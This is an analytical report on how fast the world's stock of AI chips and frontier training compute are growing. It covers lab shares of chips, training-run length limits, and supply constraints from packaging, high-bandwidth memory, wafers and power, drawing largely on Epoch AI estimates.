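| Growth per year | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Stock of Nvidia chips only | Since 2019 |
| 3.3× | New capacity, all designers | Since 2022 |
| About 3× | Stock, all designers | During 2025 |
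| 2.5× | New capacity, all designers | Since 2024 |
| 2.6× | Stock, all designers | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

The 2.3× figure is the oldest. Epoch AI calculated it before Blackwell chips had sold in large numbers, when Hopper chips still made up 77% of Nvidia's total computing power. It leaves out Google and Amazon, and it averages the boom with the slower years before ChatGPT.

Epoch AI's 3.3× is a growth rate for new computing capacity, because it comes from a line fitted to the amount sold in each quarter. Epoch AI's headline, however, describes it as the growth of total available capacity. The 90% interval runs from 2.7× to 4.1×. Incomplete data may also have lowered the estimate, since Epoch AI's table covered little more than October of the last quarter of 2025. A line fitted to the complete quarters in the table rises by about 3.9× a year, and adding the partial quarter lowers this to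 3.4×.

The stock and the new capacity can grow at different rates for a few years, but not indefinitely. Suppose that the new capacity added each year grows by a steady factor g, and let G be the growth factor of the stock in a given year. Then

G = 1 + (capacity added during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

A year later the added capacity is g times as large and the starting stock is G times as large, so the ratio in brackets changes by a factor of g/G. If G is larger than g, the ratio falls and the stock grows more slowly than the year before. If G is smaller, the ratio rises and the stock grows faster. Either way, G moves towards g. If new capacity grows 2.5× a year, a stock that has just tripled would grow 2.67× the next year, then 2.56×, then 2.52×.

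The sales record follows this pattern. The table's totals are sums of the quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026, except the total for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI published later.

| Year | New capacity (million H100e) | Growth | Sold by end of year (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6× | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
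| 2025 | about 13 | 2.5× | about 20 | 2.9× |

The growth in the first few years is somewhat exaggerated, because the record omits chips sold before 2022 and covers only Nvidia and Google until 2024. Epoch AI's own figure for new capacity in 2025 is 2.7×. The stock grew faster than new capacity in every year, and the gap narrowed after the 2023 surge.

The 2023 surge also raises any average that includes it. Quarterly sales rose 5.9× between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023. If new capacity grows 6× in one year and 2.5× in each of the next two, it grows by an average of about 3.35× a year (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5). A forecaster who used that average would be assuming another surge like 2023's every three years. Over five years, 3.3× a year gives four times as much growth as 2.5× a year.

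New capacity may already be growing more slowly than 2.5× a year. Chipmakers sold about 9 million H100e in the year to mid-2025. A 2.6× rise in the stock from about 12 million implies a further 19 million in the following year, only a little more than twice as many. These figures are rounded, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown since 2024. Any slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chips, called Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

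### What H100e leaves out

An H100e rating measures only peak 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e. The B300 has the same rating as the B200 despite having about 100 gigabytes more memory. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

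The rating also leaves out the links between chips. Large models don't fit on one chip, so chips have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, joined by fast links. Finally, H100e doesn't count the extra speed a chip can gain from arithmetic with fewer than 8 bits.

In earlier years these omissions made growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the computing speed of chips doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and the speed of reading from memory took about four years to double. Recently the omissions have made growth look slower than it was. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents. This index is the source of the 4.6× growth in agentic inference capacity mentioned earlier, which compares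 with 2.6× for 8-bit computing power. The 4.6× covers all chips sold, from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and has a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1×.

The index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens of context, about as much text as two long novels, which the model has already processed and stored in memory. The model then handles about 1,000 new tokens. This workload is typical of an agent taking another step deep into a long task, and it depends heavily on memory. One GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in its large racks, has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this workload. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 73% of the world's capacity by this measure, but 50% of its peak computing power. A workload of short questions with little context would presumably show a smaller difference.

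The interval of 4.2× to 5.1× covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, but not errors in the model of chip performance. When Epoch AI compared the performance model with measured results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the GB300 handled only about half as much work as predicted. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change. It would be lower if only Blackwell chips fell short, perhaps because software for the older chips is more mature. Halving Blackwell's contribution would lower the mid-2026 total by 37%, but growth would still be at least 2.9×. So agentic capacity probably grew faster than 8-bit computing power, though the size of the difference is less certain.

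Total agentic capacity may not keep growing at 4.6× a year. The GB300 has eight times the agentic capacity of the H200, but in Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, have only about 2.2 times that of the GB300. Growth has already begun to slow, since the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If new capacity keeps growing at 3.3× a year, growth in the total will fall to about 3.6× in the following year and then approach 3.3×, by the same arithmetic as before.

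### Errors in the count

For a single type of chip in a single quarter, Epoch AI's 90% intervals typically run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The total should be more accurate because some of the errors cancel. The revisions so far support this. After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI had to cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a large error for one product but less than 4% of the world total. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, because it now thought that Google had switched to newer models sooner.

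Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while sales are growing fast. If every chip lasted exactly N years and the stock grew by a factor g each year, 1/gᴺ of all chips ever sold would be retired. At 2.5× a year, that is 6% for a three-year life and under 3% for a four-year life. At 1.3× a year, it would be 35% for a four-year life, so a forecast that includes a sharp slowdown has to allow for retirements.

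The count also doesn't measure how much the chips are used. An installed chip counts in full even if it has no customer or is waiting for repairs.

Epoch AI's count leaves out some chip designers, including Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras, which it thinks together have less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta says it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. As of February 2026, Epoch AI also left out Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, because it lacked information. These omissions all make the count too low, as does leaving out consumer graphics cards, which some people use for AI.

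Coverage of China is weaker. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI trusts the higher number and converts it to 530,000 H100e. If Huawei had made twice as many, the world's new capacity for the year would be about 4% larger. Smuggling doesn't change the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes the smuggled chips, but it does affect estimates of which country has them. An analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that trade records from 2024 and 2025 are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China's share would still be small if those chips were counted. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the country has about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, including chips made there.

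A count of data centres offers a partly independent check. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The count confirms that much of the hardware is in place, but it can't yet confirm the total, because the 44% itself depends on an estimate of the total.

Press reports add further errors when they treat H100e as a count of actual chips. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* gives the world's capacity as "17.1 million GPUs" in one paragraph and, a few paragraphs later, correctly as the equivalent of 17.1 million H100-class chips. Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs also needed converting, because he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately. A reader who missed this would count twice as many Blackwell chips as Nvidia sold.

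A mistake about units leads to larger errors when the figure is projected forward. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* in August 2026 that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips and that the number would double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. Computing power doubles at that rate, but the number of physical chips grows more slowly. The starting figure also looks out of date. Total sales had reached 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that figure would match the chips running in mid-2026 only if installation took two quarters. Applying the same tenfold growth to the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 gives 310 million.

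### How a 2025 forecast has done

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. Dean calculated the growth rate by multiplying a 1.35× yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65× yearly increase in the total area of chips produced. His conversion to H100e also accounts for the number of bits used in calculations, but this rarely changes the result much, so the forecast is comparable with Epoch AI's count.

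In the table, the figures for 2026 and 2027 in the last two columns are projections that assume growth of about 2.5× a year.

| End of year | AI 2027 forecast (million H100e) | Sold (million H100e) | Running, one-quarter lag (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 50 | about 40 |
| 2027 | 100 | about 125 | about 100 |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was within about 10% of the number sold, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started with a stock that was too large by Epoch AI's count, mainly because he estimated more chips from companies other than Nvidia. For 2023, Dean attributed 0.8 million H100e to those companies, while Epoch AI recorded only 0.2 million, all from Google. The forecast then underestimated growth during 2025, predicting that the stock would grow 2.1× when it actually grew about 2.9×.

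The projection of 100 million now looks slightly low for chips sold and about right for chips running. Sales would reach 100 million on time even if the stock grew only 2.2× a year from mid-2026, down from 2.6× the year before.

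## What drives training growth and which drivers run out

Training compute for the largest models has grown 4–5× a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has lately grown 2.6× a year. Training compute can grow faster than the stock only if the largest runs use a growing share of the chips or last longer. Neither can continue forever, so growth in training compute must eventually slow to the growth rate of the stock.

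### Three sources of growth

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips used, the speed of those chips and the length of the training run for frontier models released since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

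(The shares compare the logarithms of the growth factors, because the factors multiply.)

Multiplying the growth rates of the three factors gives 3.6× a year, but the trend in training compute itself is 4.2× a year (3.7× to 4.6×). Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Many models lack one or more of the three figures, so each trend comes from a different set of models. Epoch AI also took the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model, and fitted a single trend to the results. This gave 4.3× a year (3.6× to 4.9×), close to the direct estimate.

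The split between the factors is less certain than the total. If the frontier means the top five models instead of the top ten, using more chips accounts for 48% of the growth. If the data start in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×. Utilisation may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1× a year in the 22 models with an estimate, but that sample is small and the 90% interval includes zero growth.

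To see which of these drivers can run out, it helps to write the largest run as a share of what the world's chips can do:

largest run = speed of the world's stock × developer's share of the stock × share of the developer's chips used for the run × length of the run × utilisation

The two shares and utilisation can't exceed 100%, and competition limits the length of the run, which leaves the stock as the only factor in this formula without a ceiling.

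### Why runs stop getting longer

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can gain by waiting to start training, because the same money will buy better chips later, but waiting also leaves less time to train. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated the best time to start in *The longest training run*. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts L years before the deadline delivers an amount of computation proportional to L × e^(−gL). This amount is largest when L = 1/g, so the best run is shorter when computation per dollar grows faster.

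Training methods improve as well as chips, and a developer largely fixes its method at the start of a run, so it has a reason to wait before starting. Growing budgets are another reason to wait, although a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Sevilla and colleagues added this possibility to their analysis in May 2026.

| What improves while the developer waits | Best run length |
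|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and training methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips, methods and budget | 6.5 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI has since updated the estimate for the case where both chips and methods improve. It now estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year, and that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. The rate g is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so the best length is 12 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3), or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because methods could improve by anywhere from 2× to 6× a year.

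This limit on the length of a training run is soft. With the same growth rates, a six-month run and a twelve-month run each achieve about 94% of the best result, while a three-month run achieves 67% and a two-year run only 46%. A developer therefore loses little by stopping at six months, and can then use the chips for something else.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, argues that developers don't plan this way. In its sample of 95 runs, the chips were on average two and a half years old, and longer runs consistently got more computation per dollar, which suggests that most developers were far from the optimum. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware progress was too hard to predict for such planning. The post also points out that chips keep their value after a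 run, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the theory assumes.

A developer that uses old chips anyway gains less by waiting, so it might train for longer than the theory predicts, but one that can reuse or rent its chips should train for less time. The longest run in the sample lasted six months, within all but the strictest of the theoretical limits. In a comment on the post, an Epoch AI researcher accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold. The limit may therefore be roughly right even if the explanation for it is wrong.

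Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, slightly slower than the 1.5× since 2018. At 1.4× a year, runs would reach Epoch AI's calculated ceiling of 8.6 months around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). A draft of this analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumed a ceiling of one year and put the date at about 2029. Its overview gives an interval of 2026 to 2036, but its detailed results give February 2028 to November 2030. The published date of May 2027 is better to use because Epoch AI calculated the ceiling instead of assuming it.

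The one recent training run with a reasonably good estimate of its length fits the trend. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days, and the trend implies about four months for a model released in early 2025. Developers have disclosed too little about later runs to show whether training runs are still getting longer.

If training runs stop getting longer, a third of the historical growth disappears. More and faster chips would together give 1.69 × 1.41, or 2.4× a year. The draft also calculates how much compute each model would have used if its chips had run for exactly one year. This adjusted compute grew 3.2× a year from 2020 (2.3–4.3×), compared with 4.8× for actual training compute. Growth without longer runs would therefore be roughly 2.4× to 3.2× a year, close to the growth of the stock.

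### How labs divide their chips

The leading developers, often called labs, use their chips for inference, experiments and final training runs. Final runs take a small share. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of the $5 billion to final runs, or about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

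MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, which allowed Denain and Wu to repeat the calculation. Final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family.

OpenAI's 9.6% is also uncertain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run by assuming the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million, most of what OpenAI spent on final runs. All these percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account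 for a larger share of the arithmetic, because experiments keep chips less busy.

Anthropic has shifted its compute towards research as it has grown. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the company's prospectus that at least 66% of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from at least 52% a year earlier. At most 27% went to serving customers.

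"Internal use" includes Anthropic's staff running Claude, so not all of the 66% goes to making models. Running Claude is inference, and the chips it occupies are unavailable for training. This kind of use is also growing quickly at OpenAI, where Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of researchers' coding-agent use, at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

Final training runs use so little of a lab's total compute that the lab can enlarge them faster than it adds chips. Raising their share from 7% to 28% would allow runs four times as large. But this can happen only once, and labs don't always want larger runs. Before September 2024, pretraining typically took about 100 times as much compute as the stages after it. New methods for training reasoning models then made those later stages much more productive. In Epoch AI's example, spending $20 million on pretraining and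 $2 million on the new methods could match spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the old ones. Epoch AI's main explanation for GPT-5's smaller training run is that OpenAI did better by improving the cheaper later stages on a smaller model.

That saving can't be repeated for long. By one estimate, labs are increasing compute for the later stages tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected in 2025 that OpenAI's next major model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The *New York Times* figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, is roughly 5 to 16 times the two estimates for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI was right if that figure is accurate.

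Labs may also pause record training runs for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

### The labs' share of the world's chips

Labs can also take a larger share of the world's chips. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI converted these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Computing power grew faster than electrical capacity, at about 4× a year compared with about 3×, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

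In September, Epoch AI published estimates for five labs at the end of 2025. The last column here compares them with a world stock of 16 million H100e.

| Lab | Million H100e | 90% interval | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
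| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 | – | 38% |

The total narrowly supports Epoch AI's earlier judgement that the five labs had less than half of the world's AI compute. But if new chips take two quarters to start running, the working stock was only 12 million H100e, and the five labs had 51% of it. The estimates for Google and Meta are particularly uncertain because both companies also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies.

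The growth rates are less certain than the levels. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending. This gives nearly the same figure as the power-based estimates for the end of 2025 but a higher one for the end of 2024, about 506,000 H100e. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2× in 2025 according to the spending-based estimates, compared with 4.5× according to the power-based ones.

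The documentation puts Anthropic's compute at 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so it would have grown 5.7× in 2025. However, the 2024 figure is based on spending, while the 2025 figure comes mainly from a memo by OpenAI, a rival, about Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's compute spending grew only 2.7× in 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to expand in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Some of this expansion doesn't add to the world's stock of computing power. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which transfers the use of about 300,000 H100 equivalents from one lab to another.

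To estimate how long this can continue, we can assume, as Epoch AI did in May, that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. The last column repeats the calculation with the stock growing 2.5× a year, which is closer to the recent rate.

| Years from start | Share if stock grows 3× | Share if stock grows 2.5× |
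|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | – |

Counting from the end of 2025, the two labs would have every AI chip in the world in 2031 in one case (after 5.6 years) and in 2029 in the other (after 3.4 years). Their growth would have to slow earlier, because other companies need chips too and have reserved many of them under long contracts. After that slowdown, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, unless investors paid to expand the stock much faster.

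### How long until one run needs every chip

A stock of 16 million H100e at 35% utilisation could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year of 16-bit arithmetic. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 0.3% of that. If the largest training run grows 5× a year and the stock grows 2.5×, the run's share doubles every year and reaches 100% after about 8.5 years, in mid-2034. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the stock's capacity and delay that date by one year.

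No developer could use every AI chip in the world for a year, so training runs would reach the limit much sooner. Because the share of available computation that a run uses doubles every year, halving the available computation brings the limit forward by one year. The table applies this to increasingly realistic runs. The figures for runs that use only OpenAI's chips are based on the company keeping its end-2025 share of the world's AI chips.

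| Chips available for the run | Length of run | Largest possible run at end of 2025 (FLOP) | Years until 5× growth reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the world's | 12 months | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 8.5 |
| All the world's | 8.6 months | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 8.0 |
| All of OpenAI's | 8.6 months | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 4.8 |
| Half of OpenAI's | 8.6 months | 6.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 |
| Half of OpenAI's | 3 months | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 |

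In the last two rows, the limit falls between early 2028 and late 2029. If OpenAI doubled its share of the world's chips, it would gain one more year.

Larger training runs also face technical obstacles. The more chips a run uses, the more data they must exchange every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that this limits how many chips can usefully take part in a run of a given length. The analysis concerns runs beyond 10²⁸ FLOP, about ten times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Training across several sites, as developers did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, gets around the size limit of a single data centre, but the chips still have to exchange data.

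None of these limits seems to have held back training growth in 2026. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100e. At 35% utilisation, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in three months. That is four times the figure for GPT-6 Astra and about enough to keep the record on its 5× trend.

The largest known training run has used a shrinking share of the world's compute. Training GPT-6 Astra took computation equal to a little over 0.2% of what the 40 million H100e expected to be running at the end of 2026 could do in a year. Grok 4's share a year earlier was 0.3%. An undisclosed larger run could reverse this decline.

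### Forecasts of slower growth

Several forecasters expected growth to fall below 5× before any of these shares reached 100%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last because a lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but larger expansions may need new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories.

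Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. OpenAI would then have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030, and its average growth from $15 billion would be about 1.5× a year instead of 2.2×. This slowdown applies to a lab's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years by taking a larger share of that total.

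So far, OpenAI's spending growth has sped up. Spending rose 2.4× in 2025, to $16.3 billion, and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times as much. Longer lead times may still slow growth later, but they had not done so at the scale OpenAI had reached.

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also considered construction delays. If a cluster ten times as large took four years to build, the number of chips in a training run would grow about 1.8× a year. That is slightly faster than the 1.69× a year that Epoch AI measured for the period since 2018. With chips also getting 1.4× faster each year, training compute would grow 2.5× a year.

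*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, instead compares the speed of the largest training systems. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, giving it about 160 times the computing speed of the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022. That is growth of 3.55× a year, excluding any change in run length. The post predicts that this growth will slow after 2028.

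In a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, Edelman, who leads Epoch AI's work on data and trends, said growth had probably already slowed to below 5× and would settle at 2.5× to 3×, mainly because training runs would stop getting longer. Developers need months after pretraining to turn a model into a product, and Edelman thought they would accept at most about three to six months of training before starting that work. xAI had trained Grok 3 on only part of its cluster, using about 80,000 of 100,000 to 200,000 chips. Developers could keep up 5× for a couple of years by using whole clusters, but Edelman didn't expect them to.

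Growth of 2.5× to 3× a year would still produce enormous training runs. Sevilla and Edelman thought the largest would reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. Five years of such growth from Grok 4, the record at the end of 2025, would give 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so their figure doesn't require a return to 5×. Growth of 5× a year would give 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5× a year over the same five years, a run that size would use 9% of what the world's AI chips could do in a year, nearly as much as OpenAI's share at the end of 2025.

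## Chips, power and construction as limits

Training runs can't grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips for long, so the size of future models and any date when machine thinking exceeds human thinking both depend on how long that stock can keep growing. Forecasters can test a projection by calculating the wafers, memory, power and buildings it would require and comparing these with what suppliers plan to deliver.

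This example starts from the 40 million H100e that should be running at the end of 2026 and assumes the stock doubles or triples each year. Factories have to supply only each year's additions, which are half the year-end stock if it doubles and two thirds if it triples.

| Projection | Running at end of year (million H100e) | Added during the year (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 at 2× | 160 | 80 |
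| 2028 at 3× | 360 | 240 |
| 2030 at 2× | 640 | 320 |
| 2030 at 3× | 3,240 | 2,160 |

On the recent trend, chipmakers will sell about 30 million H100e in 2026.

### Packaging, memory and wafers

A chip factory (a fab) makes the dies that do an AI chip's arithmetic by processing and cutting up leading-edge wafers, which are silicon discs 12 inches across. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of these wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of the DRAM that ordinary computers use as working memory, feeds data to the dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them, so the leading AI chips depend on a TSMC process called CoWoS.

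The table gives world supply according to Epoch AI. AI's share here means the share that went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Input | Supply in 2024 | Supply in 2025 | AI's share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 350,000 wafers | 640,000 wafers | 87% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $18 billion | $35 billion | 90% |
| Leading-edge wafers | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 10% |

AI chips still use only a tenth of the supply of leading-edge wafers, so their designers can get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. Apple took around 90% of TSMC's newest wafers in 2023, which shows that one kind of customer can buy most of the supply. Outbidding others doesn't help much with packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because AI already uses nearly all of both. AI chip designers can get much more of either only if the supply grows.

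Packaging ran short first. The four designers used 98–99% of the supply around the start of 2025, and their share fell to about 85% after TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during the year. HBM then became the tighter limit, as the designers' share of HBM supply rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. It also expects leading-edge wafers to become a more serious limit, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

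TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses estimates of 90,000 to 110,000, while techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites 120,000 to 140,000 from the research firm TrendForce. Memory makers have less room to expand. They have nowhere to put extra manufacturing tools, according to upcurious's *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

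We can convert H100e into wafers using figures from 2025. That year, the four designers used about 560,000 packaging wafers and 380,000 leading-edge wafers and sold about 12.5 million H100e, or roughly 22 H100e per packaging wafer and 33 per leading-edge wafer. Both ratios are probably somewhat low, because some of the wafers went into chips that were still unsold at the end of the year. The example assumes that both rise 1.35× a year, the gain in chip efficiency that Dean used for the AI 2027 forecast. At that rate, there would be enough packaging in 2026 for 30 to 36 million H100e, in line with the 30 million that chipmakers should sell.

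The example assumes that each H100e keeps needing as much memory as it does now. A B200 has 76 gigabytes per H100e and a B300 has 114. Upcurious expects AI to take about 20% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2026, so adding 80 million H100e instead of 30 million would take 53% of that capacity.

| Projection | Packaging wafers per month | Leading-edge wafers per year | Memory, as a share of 2026 DRAM capacity |
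|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 at 2× | 120,000 | 1.0 million | 53% |
| 2028 at 3× | 370,000 | 3.0 million | 160% |
| 2030 at 2× | 270,000 | 2.2 million | 210% |
| 2030 at 3× | 1.8 million | 15 million | 1,440% |

Chip packaging wouldn't prevent AI computing from growing 2× a year. By the end of 2026, TSMC should have about enough packaging capacity for 2028 at that rate. Growth of 3× a year would require TSMC to more than triple its capacity in the 18 months after the end of 2026, a pace it has exceeded only in 2024.

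The supply of leading-edge wafers would also be sufficient for 2× growth. Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, projected that supply would grow 5–20% a year. At 20%, fabs would make 6.6 million wafers in 2028 and 9.5 million in 2030. AI would need about a quarter of the 2030 total at 2× growth, but more than all of it at 3×. Supply can grow faster than 20%, since Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates put growth at about 50% in 2025. It would have to keep growing 50% a year to 2030 to support 3× growth, and even then AI would use half of the wafers produced.

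Memory is the tightest of the three. Even at 2×, AI chips would need half of today's DRAM capacity in 2028 and twice today's capacity in 2030. DRAM capacity will grow, each wafer will hold more data, and designers can give each chip less memory relative to its speed, as they did before the recent generations. But HBM already takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and upcurious expects the next generation to take nearly four times as much.

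### Power for AI

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. The 30 GW comes to 1.5 kilowatts for each of the 20 million H100e sold by then, including cooling and other equipment. Chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and the example assumes that the whole stock improves at that rate.

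| Projection | Kilowatts per H100e | AI power capacity (GW) | Average yearly addition over the previous two years (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 1.07 | 43 | – |
| 2028 at 2× | 0.55 | 87 | 22 |
| 2028 at 3× | 0.55 | 197 | 77 |
| 2030 at 2× | 0.28 | 179 | 46 |
| 2030 at 3× | 0.28 | 904 | 354 |

If AI computing kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5× a year, it would need about 140 GW of power in 2028 and 440 GW in 2030. All the power stations in the United States have a capacity of about 1,200 GW. During the American gas boom of 2000 to 2010, companies added a net 25 GW of gas-fired capacity a year. Growth of 2× a year would require adding slightly less than that worldwide each year until 2028, and nearly twice the boom's rate in the two years after. Growth of 3× a year would require three times the boom's rate until 2028, then fourteen times.

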